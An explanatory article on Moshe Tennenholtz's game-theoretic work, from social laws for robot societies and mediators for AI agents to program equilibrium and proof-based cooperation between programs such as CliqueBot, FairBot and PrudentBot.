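# Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium and cooperation between agents that read each other's code

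## Who is Moshe Tennenholtz, and how does he think societies of AI agents should be governed?

Moshe Tennenholtz is an Israeli computer scientist and game theorist at the Technion in Haifa. He studies multi-agent systems, in which many programs, robots or people pursue their own goals in a shared environment. In 2004 he introduced program equilibrium, showing that players who submit programs that can read one another's code can cooperate where ordinary players cannot. This result is part of an effort, now more than three decades old, to deal with the fact that agents who each choose sensibly for themselves can settle on an outcome they all dislike.

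In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 1 therefore does better by defecting in either case, and so does Player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting alone.

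Neither player has made a mistake, so cleverer players would do no better. A better outcome requires changing the situation, and much of Tennenholtz's work can be read as a study of different ways to do that.

Tennenholtz took his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in 1991, spent two years at Stanford and joined the Technion in 1993, according to his Technion profile. From 2008 to 2014 he was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, where he founded the basic research activity at the company's Israeli development centre. He won the 2012 Autonomous Agents Research Award. According to Microsoft Research, the award citation lists the first formal studies of social laws for multi-agent systems, work on ranking systems and the notion of program equilibrium. He has also won the Allen Newell and John McCarthy awards.

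### Social laws

Tennenholtz's earliest remedy was to restrict what agents may do. He developed it with Yoram Moses, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, starting with a technical report in 1990. One example in their *Artificial Social Systems* is a warehouse where fifty robots fetch and store goods for different customers. A central controller could plan every movement, but the resources it needs grow dramatically with the number of robots, and the whole warehouse depends on its reliability. The robots could instead plan independently and sort out conflicts as they arise, but this is a poor idea if conflicts do serious harm. Moses and Tennenholtz proposed fixing some restrictions in advance and letting each agent plan freely within them, much as people do on the roads. They called the choice of restrictions the golden mean problem, because agents get in each other's way if too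 little is forbidden and cannot get anything done if too much is.

Yoav Shoham of Stanford and Tennenholtz formalized the idea in a 1992 conference paper, then at greater length in the article *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995). In the article's model, an agent is always in one of finitely many states. Its actions move it between states, but where it ends up may also depend on what other agents do. A social law forbids agents from taking certain actions in states that meet specified conditions. A legal plan gives an agent a permitted action for every state. The designer marks some states as focal, roughly those where agents may start or may want to go. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that will take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

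Their worked example is an n-by-n grid of squares with robots moving on it. Each robot receives destinations at random times, and two robots on the same square count as a collision. Even if the robots cannot sense each other, they can avoid collisions and eventually reach their destinations by following a single rule, which is to keep moving along the same snaking loop through every square. On a 100-by-100 grid, though, a robot may need 9,999 moves to reach the square just behind it.

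Shoham and Tennenholtz give a better law for robots that can see the squares next to them. They lay a coarser grid of one-way streets over the fine one, with directions alternating from street to street. At junctions, the robot that arrived first goes first, and ties go to robots travelling along columns. Inside each block between streets, robots follow a prescribed route with prescribed waits so that they don't block one another. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n steps. A trip of length n therefore takes up to about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. Each robot still chooses its own destinations and the order in which to visit them.

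People designed those traffic laws by hand. Finding a useful law for any given system by computer is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof encodes a logic puzzle, the search for true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z". Each clause becomes a step the agent must take, and each term in the clause becomes an action that works only if the law forbids the action for the opposite term. A useful law therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

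Moses and Tennenholtz proved a similar theorem in their own model, but they also saw reasons for optimism. A computer can quickly check a proposed law if it comes with the plans it permits, and the designer has to solve the problem only once, before the system starts running. Shoham and Tennenholtz also found restricted cases that are tractable, for instance when an agent's state splits into separate components and only a few laws apply to each one.

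A larger gap is that all of this assumes agents obey the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged this and asked how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. A law that permits only cooperation would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma if everyone obeyed it, but a lone lawbreaker would get a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Tennenholtz (1998) addressed this problem with *stable* social laws, which are irrational to break. The law requiring cooperation is not stable unless some authority enforces it.

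### Conventions without a designer

Sometimes nobody can write the law in advance. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) imagine factory robots that, after five years of operation, receive parts that need one of two new attachment widgets. Either widget will work as long as all the robots use the same one. The original programmer could not have written "use widget A", because the widgets did not exist yet. So Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for rules that rely only on an agent's own experience and don't mention the names of actions or the identities of other agents.

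Under their rule, Highest Cumulative Reward, each agent remembers what it has earned from each action over some recent period and switches when the other action has earned more in total than its current one. In the simulations, 100 agents started with random choices. At each step, two agents drawn at random played a coordination game that gave each +1 if their choices matched and −1 if they did not. After 800 steps, when the average agent had played only 16 times, more than 85 per cent of the agents were choosing the same action in 3,010 of 4,000 trials.

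Agents that wiped their memory every time they changed their choice did better, reaching the same level of agreement in 3,298 trials. Forgetting helps because old experience reflects choices that the population has since changed. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that any rule of this kind needs at least on the order of n log n steps for n agents, and their own rule came close to that with a well-chosen memory length.

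The same rule eventually produces cooperation in Shoham and Tennenholtz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is surprising because the agents never reason about each other. Mutual cooperation gives each agent +1 and mutual defection gives each −2, so when two defectors meet, both lose, and their records tilt against defection. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, no agent ever loses anything, and the theorem no longer applies. Even in the favourable version, convergence was so slow that they judged the rule useless for most practical purposes. A programmer could also profit from everyone else's cooperation by entering an agent that always defects, so the approach still assumes obedience, now in which learning rule people install.

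### Mediators for AI agents

Companies and individuals now choose their own language-model agents to bargain, search and trade for them, and Tennenholtz's recent work is about that choice. In *Artificial Social Intelligence*, Tennenholtz and his Technion colleague Omer Madmon argue that AI alignment has focused on the relation between one model and the people it serves, which is not enough because "individually aligned systems can produce collectively misaligned behavior". They present the study of whole populations of agents as a supplement to ordinary alignment work. In the abstract of a Technion talk with the same title, Tennenholtz grants that an organisation must coordinate its own agents, but says the harder problem arises among agents with different incentives and technologies.

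Ronen Gradwohl, Eilam Shapira and Tennenholtz draw their best evidence from lending. They showed that when several banks use software to decide who gets a loan, the market as a whole can treat two groups of borrowers unequally even if each bank's classifier satisfies a common fairness test called equal opportunity. This can happen because the banks' decisions are more closely correlated for one group than for the other, or because the banks draw on overlapping but different pools of applicants. In experiments on real and synthetic loan data, they found significant violations of fairness across the market.

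A second case, from web search, seems weaker. Agents that rewrite documents to rank higher succeed far more often when they use the same technology as the ranking system. An agent built on the Llama language model scored 0.640 for promotion against a Llama ranker, but about 0.09 against rankers that match words. This interaction is real, but it isn't obvious that searchers are worse off when a publisher's agent fails to raise its page's rank.

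*Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) proposes using mediators to address such failures. A mediator is a third party that changes a game's outcome by restricting options, promising payments, recommending actions or controlling information. The paper treats the design of agents as a game in its own right, where a move is the choice of which agent to deploy.

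In their main example two parties send agents to bargain over a contract. Player 1 chooses an expensive model or a cheap one. Player 2 makes the same choice and also decides whether to give the agent a tool for looking up market prices. Better models enlarge the total to be shared. The tool adds some efficiency, but it also shifts bargaining power towards Player 2. After costs, the payoffs are as follows, with Player 1's first in each cell:

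| | Player 1 expensive | Player 1 cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 expensive, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2 cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Player 2 expensive, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2 cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is better for Player 1 in every row, and the cheap model with the tool is better for Player 2 in both columns. So they end up with 3.90 each, a total of 7.80. If both had bought the expensive model and not used the tool, Player 1 would have received 3.91 and Player 2 4.23, a total of 8.14. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's best choice leaves both worse off, but here the choices are what to buy rather than whether to cooperate or defect.

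If a platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, but the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85, and the total rises to 8.47. Madmon and Tennenholtz count this as an improvement because they measure the sum of payoffs, but Player 2 drops from 3.90 to 3.85. A transfer of 0.06 from Player 1 would leave both better off than before the ban, but the ban alone does not provide it. Later in the paper, they address the general problem by suggesting that a mediator might have to accept only changes that leave nobody worse off. They also chose the functions behind these numbers, so the example proves that such traps can exist among agent designers but doesn't show how common they are.

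In their payment example, two parties must choose a format for their agents' negotiations, either free language or structured messages. Player 1 and Player 2 get 5 and 3 if both choose language, 3 and 5 if both choose structure, and −2 each if they choose differently. Either match is an equilibrium, so the parties may well fail to coordinate. The mediator promises Player 1 a bonus of 6 only if Player 1 chooses language and Player 2 chooses structure. This raises Player 1's payoff in that case from −2 to 4, which beats the 3 from switching to structure. Language is now Player 1's better choice whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 can see this and also chooses language, since 3 is better than −2. Because both choose language, the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

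The idea goes back to Monderer and Tennenholtz (2003), in *K-Implementation*. Dov Monderer, also of the Technion, and Tennenholtz considered an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game, forbid anything or charge anyone, but whose promises to pay the players believe. The k is the amount the outsider really ends up paying. To make an outcome z the only reasonable one, the cheapest scheme costs

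$$k(z) = g_1(z) + g_2(z) + \dots + g_n(z)$$

where n is the number of players and $g_i(z)$ is the most that player i could gain by abandoning z while everyone else keeps to it. At a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by leaving, so the sum is zero and the promises are free. They are free *only* at a Nash equilibrium.

That condition limits the method considerably. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so inducing cooperation costs 4, the same amount by which it raises the players' total. In the bargaining game, the formula shows that getting both parties to buy expensive models without the tool costs 1.74 and raises total welfare by 0.34. Credible promises can select among existing equilibria at no cost, but creating a new one requires actual payments or some other device, such as program equilibrium, which doesn't need anyone to fund payments.

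Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation would sometimes be impractical. A platform can ban a tool only if it controls access to the tool, and payments need someone who can meter and enforce them, which open-source and decentralised settings often lack. They also discuss the objection that markets correct themselves and that clumsy intervention does harm. They concede much of this, replying that mediation is not always needed and that researchers should work out how to tell when it is. That is sensible, but it means the case for mediation depends on diagnostic methods that nobody has built yet. The harms described in the two position papers are lost welfare, unfairness and market failure, and neither paper addresses catastrophic risk from AI.

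### Predicting what people will do

A mediator also has to anticipate how people and agents will respond to an intervention, and Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest using predictive models for this. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that aligned language models, the kind usually used, are often the wrong choice for predicting human decisions. They compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further towards responses people approve of. They gave both models the record of a game up to the point where a human had to decide, then checked which model's probabilities for the possible choices tracked the human decisions more closely.

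On 10,050 decisions in bargaining, negotiation, persuasion and repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, base models won 213 comparisons and aligned models won 22. Aligned models won 57 to 14 in games played only once and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Within bargaining, aligned models won 61 to 32 in the opening round but lost 82 to 4 in later rounds.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people ought to play and how they actually play. Over repeated rounds people bluff and retaliate, and training a model for approval makes it expect less of that behavior. Simple forgetting would not explain the pattern, since the aligned models are better at some of the tasks. The study covers only models with public weights, and the humans in the repeated games were playing against language models, mostly without being told so. Still, anyone who tests a market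 rule on people simulated by aligned models may see a population that behaves better than the real one.

### Other work

With Ronen Brafman, Tennenholtz also devised R-max, a learning algorithm that explores by treating untried actions as if they gave the highest possible reward. With Ariel Procaccia he studied mechanism design without money, where a designer must elicit honest answers without using payments, and with Monderer he studied mediators that play on behalf of those who delegate to them. He has also developed axioms for ranking and reputation systems, analysed how publishers compete for position in search engines and recommendation feeds, and predicted human choices in persuasion games played in ordinary language. His work on efficient learning equilibrium is the closest to program equilibrium. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) objected that theorists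 usually assume every agent runs the same learning algorithm, even though rival designers have no reason to coordinate on one. They instead required the algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium, so that no designer gains by switching to a different one, and proved that such algorithms exist for repeated games in which the players can see each other's actions and payoffs.

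## What did "Program Equilibrium" prove, and what did it leave unsolved?

In 1945, John von Neumann's draft report on the EDVAC computer described the idea that a program is both a set of instructions for a machine to carry out and a file that the program itself or another program can read and compare with other files. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) applied this idea to games. When players submit programs that read one another, each player can make their action depend on what the others submitted, even in a game they play only once.

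Conditional promises such as "I will cooperate if you will" can be ambiguous or contradictory. If both players commit to matching the other's action, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, give the example of two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Tennenholtz's programs avoid these problems because they respond to the other program's text, which is already fixed when they run, rather than to the action it will produce.

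### The program game

Take any game with n players, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff function $U_i$ for each player i. In the program game, player i submits a program $p_i$. Each program reads all the submitted texts and then names an action, or a set of probabilities from which the computer draws an action. A full set of programs therefore gives each player an expected payoff $U_i(p_1, \dots, p_n)$. The programs form a program equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative program $p_i'$,

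$$U_i(p_1, \dots, p_i', \dots, p_n) \le U_i(p_1, \dots, p_i, \dots, p_n)$$

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs. The definition is incomplete without a set of allowed programs, so Tennenholtz defined a small programming language in an appendix. A program in this language can store an action in a variable, test whether two items (including two program texts) are equal, branch on the result, and issue a final DO command. The language has no loops, so every program stops. A player who submits an invalid program gets a payoff worse than any in the original game.

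For the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players submit this:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0);
ELSE DO(0,1);
STOP;
```

P1 and P2 are the two players' texts. DO(1,0) means "cooperate for certain", and DO(0,1) means "defect for certain". Later researchers call this program CliqueBot. When two copies meet, the texts match and each player gets 3.

Now suppose Player 2 submits CliqueBot and Player 1 submits any other program. The texts differ, so Player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating, and 1 − x by cooperating with probability x. No alternative program gets more than 1, while submitting CliqueBot gets 3. Player 1 could get 5 only by defecting while Player 2 cooperates, but Player 2's program never cooperates with a text that differs from its own. The same reasoning applies to Player 2, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

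None of this contradicts the argument that defection is better whatever the other player does. That argument holds the other player's action fixed. In the program game, a player who switches programs also changes what the opponent's program does.

### The folk theorem

Economists had long known that patient players who repeat a game can sustain almost any reasonable outcome by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it, a result called the folk theorem. Tennenholtz proved a version for games played once.

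Each player has a *threat point*, the payoff to which the others can hold that player down if they set out to do so:

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} U_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

Here $s_{-i}$ is a choice of strategies by everyone except i, who may each randomise independently, and $s_i$ is i's best reply to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1 for both players, since a player whose opponent is sure to defect can still get 1 by defecting.

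Now pick any strategies $f_1, \dots, f_n$, possibly randomised, that give every player at least their threat point. The theorem states that some program equilibrium produces exactly this play. To prove it, Tennenholtz gave all the players one shared text containing a table. The table lists each player's part in the agreed play. It also lists, for every player i, what each of the others must do to hold i down to $v_i$. When the program runs on behalf of player j, it goes through these steps:

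1. It compares the other players' texts with its own, in order of player number.
2. If it finds a text that differs, say player i's, it carries out j's part in punishing i and stops.
3. If every text matches, it plays $f_j$.

The players can submit identical texts and still act differently because the language lets a program check which player it is acting for.

If all players submit the shared text, their programs play as agreed. If player i alone submits something else, every other program finds that only i's text differs and punishes i. Player i then gets at most $v_i$, whatever the new program does. The agreed play gives i at least that much, so no player gains by deviating alone.

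Conversely, no program equilibrium gives any player less than their threat point $v_i$. Tennenholtz's proof does not spell this out, but the argument is short. Programs in this language can test only whether texts are equal, so they respond the same way to every text that matches nobody else's. A player getting less than $v_i$ can predict that response, write a new text that plays the best reply to it, and get at least $v_i$.

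The theorem permits lopsided deals in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Player 1 cooperates for certain and Player 2 cooperates with probability 2/3. Player 1 expects 3 × 2/3 = 2, and Player 2 expects 3 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3, or about 3.67. Player 1 can't gain by switching programs, because any other program would earn at most 1. Player 2 might like to defect more often, but changing the probability would change its program's text, and Player 1's program would respond by defecting. Even a deal that gives Player 2 about 4.33 and Player 1 exactly 1 is an equilibrium.

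### Who thought of it before

Neither the trick nor its use in the Prisoner's Dilemma was new in 2004. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's code, and proposed a strategy, MIRROR, that cooperates only with its own copies. Howard's programming problem was harder than Tennenholtz's, because Tennenholtz's language supplies a program with its own text, while Howard's programs had to recognise themselves without that help. A program cannot contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would need to contain another, and so on.

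Howard's solution was a program made of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with that passage in quotation marks, so only a copy passes. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. Just before publication, he added a note that Preston McAfee had independently found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

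In the 1990s the economist Ariel Rubinstein treated the choice of such machines as a game. He pointed out that two self-recognising machines are in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and left the proof of an extension to other two-player games as an exercise for readers. Tennenholtz mentioned Howard and the philosopher Peter Danielson only briefly, as people who had discussed conditional moves.

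Tennenholtz added a named equilibrium concept for games in general, a programming language that defines the set of strategies exactly, and a theorem covering any number of players and randomised play. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. That seems fair if the general theorem counts as part of the formalising.

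### Programs that might never stop

Banning loops guarantees that every program gives an answer, but it rules out most programs people normally write. Lifting the ban brings back a kind of circularity, because if each program tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows arbitrary programs and multiplies each player's payoff by $\delta^t$, where t is the number of steps the player's program takes and δ is slightly below 1. A program that never answers gets nothing. With Fortnow's suggested δ of about $1 - 10^{-12}$, a program that runs for a billion steps loses about 0.1% of its payoff.

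In Fortnow's equilibrium, a program first checks whether its opponent has the expected text. If not, it runs the opponent's program to find out what the opponent will do, then picks the action that hurts the opponent most. A deviator could submit a program that runs forever, but the punishing program would then run forever too, and both players would get zero. The equilibrium still holds because the deviator gains nothing.

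Punishment can also be harsher in Fortnow's model than in Tennenholtz's. In a game where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, a player can normally win half the time by choosing at random. But Fortnow's programs are deterministic once submitted, so a punisher who has run the deviator's program can predict its choice and win every time.

Fortnow's folk theorem covers two-player games with non-negative payoffs in which each player has some outcome better than their punishment. In these games, players can get within any chosen margin of their target payoffs if δ is close enough to 1. The better outcome is required because a player without one would save time by answering at once, without reading anything.

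The method also works in some games with no ordinary equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a whole number, the larger number wins $100, and a tie splits the money. Any choice can be beaten by a larger one, so there is no Nash equilibrium and no program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense. Fortnow's programs name 1 if the texts are as expected, and otherwise run the opponent's program and add 1 to its number. Each player gets just under $50.

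### Sharing a coin toss

A different restriction comes from the way Tennenholtz's programs randomise. Each can draw its own action at random, but the draws are independent, and this puts some good outcomes out of reach. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two firms deciding whether to enter a market:

| | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 enters** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

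Entering is better whatever the other firm does, so ordinary play gives each firm 1. The ideal would be to toss a coin for the market, which is worth 5 each on average. With independent draws, if both firms enter with probability p, each expects

$$p^2 \times 1 + p(1-p) \times 10 = 10p - 9p^2$$

This is highest at p = 5/9, where it is 25/9, or about 2.78. The rest of the value is lost because sometimes both firms enter and sometimes neither does.

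Kalai and colleagues replaced programs with commitment devices, a more general category that includes anything that selects a player's action based on the opponent's device. They also let players choose their devices at random, and showed how this allows two players to toss a coin together without trusting each other. Each player submits a description of the joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, the devices add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. In the entry game, the plan could be that Firm 1 enters alone if the result is below 0.5 and Firm 2 enters alone otherwise. If the numbers are 0.30 and 0.85, they add up to 1.15, which leaves 0.15, so Firm 1 enters alone.

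Neither firm can rig the draw, because the remainder is uniformly random if either number is, whatever the other number was. If a firm submits a different plan, its opponent falls back to entering, and the deviating firm gets at most 1.

With this construction, Kalai and colleagues proved that two players can reach any outcome that gives each at least their threat point, including outcomes that need a shared coin toss. Each player can also make no commitment and play the original game. The theorem covers only two players because larger games raise questions that the model leaves open, such as whether a group may use devices that outsiders cannot see. Fortnow noted that the same technique would extend Tennenholtz's result if players could choose their programs at random.

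### Deviating in groups

Program equilibrium only guards against players who deviate alone. For example, three players might share a prize of 6 that any two of them can seize and divide as they like. Programs can enforce an equal split of 2 each, since a lone deviator would lose everything to the other two. But if two players change their programs together, they can take 3 each.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, took up this problem using a mediator that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. Nobody has to delegate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. This turns the game into the following one:

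| | Player 2 delegates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is at least as good as either alternative in every column. If both players delegate, no joint change makes both better off. Delegation by both is therefore a strong equilibrium, an outcome in which no group of players can change strategies together and make all its members better off. Strong equilibria are rare in ordinary games.

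The main theorem, which Tennenholtz summarised in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), applies to symmetric games, where the players are interchangeable. If a symmetric game is also balanced, it has a strong mediated equilibrium that yields the highest possible total payoff. A game is balanced if the players can share what they achieve together in such a way that no group would do better on its own. The three-player prize fails this test. However the players divide the 6, the two with the smallest shares have at most 4 between them, so both would gain by seizing everything, and no mediator can remove that incentive.

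For games that are not balanced, Monderer and Tennenholtz have a weaker guarantee. An equilibrium that protects against groups of up to k players exists in any symmetric game whose number of players is divisible by k! (1 × 2 × … × k). This covers pairs when the number of players is even, and groups of up to three when it is a multiple of six. For other numbers of players, such an equilibrium may or may not exist. Tennenholtz noted that Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, though its members cannot hand their votes to a mediator.

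*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives an example in which a mediator lowers the total cost by treating jobs equally on average. Suppose ten equal jobs each choose between two machines. A job's cost on the first machine is slightly more than 1. Its cost on the second is 0, unless all ten jobs use that machine, in which case each has a cost of 1. The second machine always has the lower cost, so all ten choose it and each has a cost of 1. A mediator can instead send one job, drawn at random, to the first machine and the rest to the second, which reduces each job's expected cost to little more than 0.1. If one job opts out, the mediator sends all the others to the second machine, so the job that left has a cost of at least 1 on either machine.

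Symmetry is important here. Davis and colleagues found that with just two jobs of unequal size, and machines whose delay grows in proportion to their load, the best mediated outcome can be about 21 per cent worse than the optimum. Mediation also requires a third party that everyone trusts to act as announced, whereas in Tennenholtz's program game the computer only has to run the programs the players submit.

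### Matching texts and choosing an equilibrium

All of these extensions still require the players to match in some respect. Fortnow's programs run an unfamiliar opponent only to punish it, so they treat a cooperative program with different text no better than a hostile one. The devices of Kalai and colleagues must describe exactly the same joint plan.

The requirement is strictest for CliqueBot. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to the self-recognising program and updating its stored copy produces a new program that behaves the same way but belongs to a different type. Each version cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other, so two players who both want to cooperate but submit different versions get 1 each instead of 3. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls text comparison "characteristically fragile".

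Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, which would let otherwise different programs cooperate, but two programmers would still have to write that subroutine identically. Comparing what programs do instead of how they are written would avoid this requirement, but van der Hoek and colleagues note that this is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike.

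Tennenholtz's theorem adds a cooperative equilibrium to the game, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) confirms. If Player 2 submits a program that always defects, Player 1 gets at most 1 with any program, and so can't do better than always defecting too.

CliqueBot loses nothing against unconditional defectors. Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each playing every other program once. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each MIRROR would score 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 17, and each defector 9. A small group can therefore do well among defectors, but only if its members agree on a program text.

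The folk theorem makes that agreement harder, because each acceptable deal has its own program text. If Player 1 submits the program for an equal split and Player 2 submits the one that gives Player 2 a payoff of 3.67, each program treats the other as a deviator and both players get 1. Players who can agree on an exact text beforehand could almost sign a contract, although they would not need a court to enforce it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own construction needs "substantial coordination" to do better than the punishment payoffs. They suggest offering a default plan that players could commit to without writing it out, such as the one with the highest total payoff that still gives each player at least their threat point.

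## Can programs cooperate by proving things about each other?

CliqueBot compares texts without working out what its opponent will do, so a stray space can prevent cooperation. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The opponent's programming language and layout don't matter, as long as the proof exists.

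FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Without the theorem, the reasoning seems circular. Each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent with that rule.

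### Löb's theorem and FairBot

FairBot needs a formal system in which to write its proofs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode texts, so PA can also express facts about programs and about its own proofs. Write $PA \vdash \varphi$ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical statement that a PA proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem is:

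$$\text{if } PA \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } PA \vdash \varphi$$

In words, if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ. This doesn't make every statement provable, because even if everything PA proves is true, PA usually can't prove that about its own proofs. If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, PA would have to prove its own consistency, and by the theorem it would then prove 0 = 1 too. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

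The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that states "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose PA proves Ψ. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves that Ψ is provable, and together with Ψ this gives a proof of φ. By the theorem's condition, φ is then true. So if PA proves Ψ, then φ is true, which is what Ψ states. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves Ψ, and therefore φ.

Now take two FairBots, which different people may have written in different languages. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

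1. $(\Box A \to B) \land (\Box B \to A)$. This comes from reading the code: each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. $(\Box A \land \Box B) \to (A \land B)$. If both proofs exist, both programs cooperate.
3. $\Box(A \land B) \to (\Box A \land \Box B)$. A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each one.
4. $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$. This joins line 3 to line 2.
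5. $A \land B$. Line 4 is the condition of Löb's theorem, with "both cooperate" as φ.

So a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs find it, and each player gets 3.

The same argument doesn't work for defection. Even if PA proved that both programs defect, they would defect only if PA did not also prove that they cooperate. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove its own consistency. The two cases differ because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects only by default.

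FairBot is also unexploitable if its proof system is sound, meaning that the system proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate with it, so the opponent does cooperate. A player who switches away from FairBot while the other keeps it therefore gets 3 if both programs cooperate and at most 1 otherwise. So two FairBots are a program equilibrium, as two CliqueBots are, but their source code doesn't have to be identical. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems can reproduce the argument above.

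### PrudentBot

FairBot does leave something on the table. Against a program that always cooperates it gets 3, when it could defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra payoff without losing the cooperation of FairBot or of its own copies. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against a program that always defects

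PA+1 is PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. The second check tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on whom it faces. PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator, which fails this check because it cooperates even with an unconditional defector.

The second check needs a stronger system because PA can't prove its own consistency. Suppose PrudentBot faces FairBot. It has to prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, which FairBot does because PA contains no proof that the defector will cooperate. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that PA doesn't prove some statement also proves that PA is consistent. PA therefore can't complete this check, but PA+1 can. PA proves that the defector defects, so if PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that the defector cooperates. FairBot's search therefore fails and it defects. PrudentBot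 passes the test for the same reason, and once the second check succeeds, the five-line argument applies again. If both checks used PA, PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with itself.

The table gives the payoff to the program named in each row.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
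| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The test against a third party is essential for distinguishing FairBot from an unconditional cooperator. Suppose a program bases its choice only on what PA can prove about how its opponent acts towards it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The program then has no basis for treating FairBot differently from an unconditional cooperator, so it must treat them alike.

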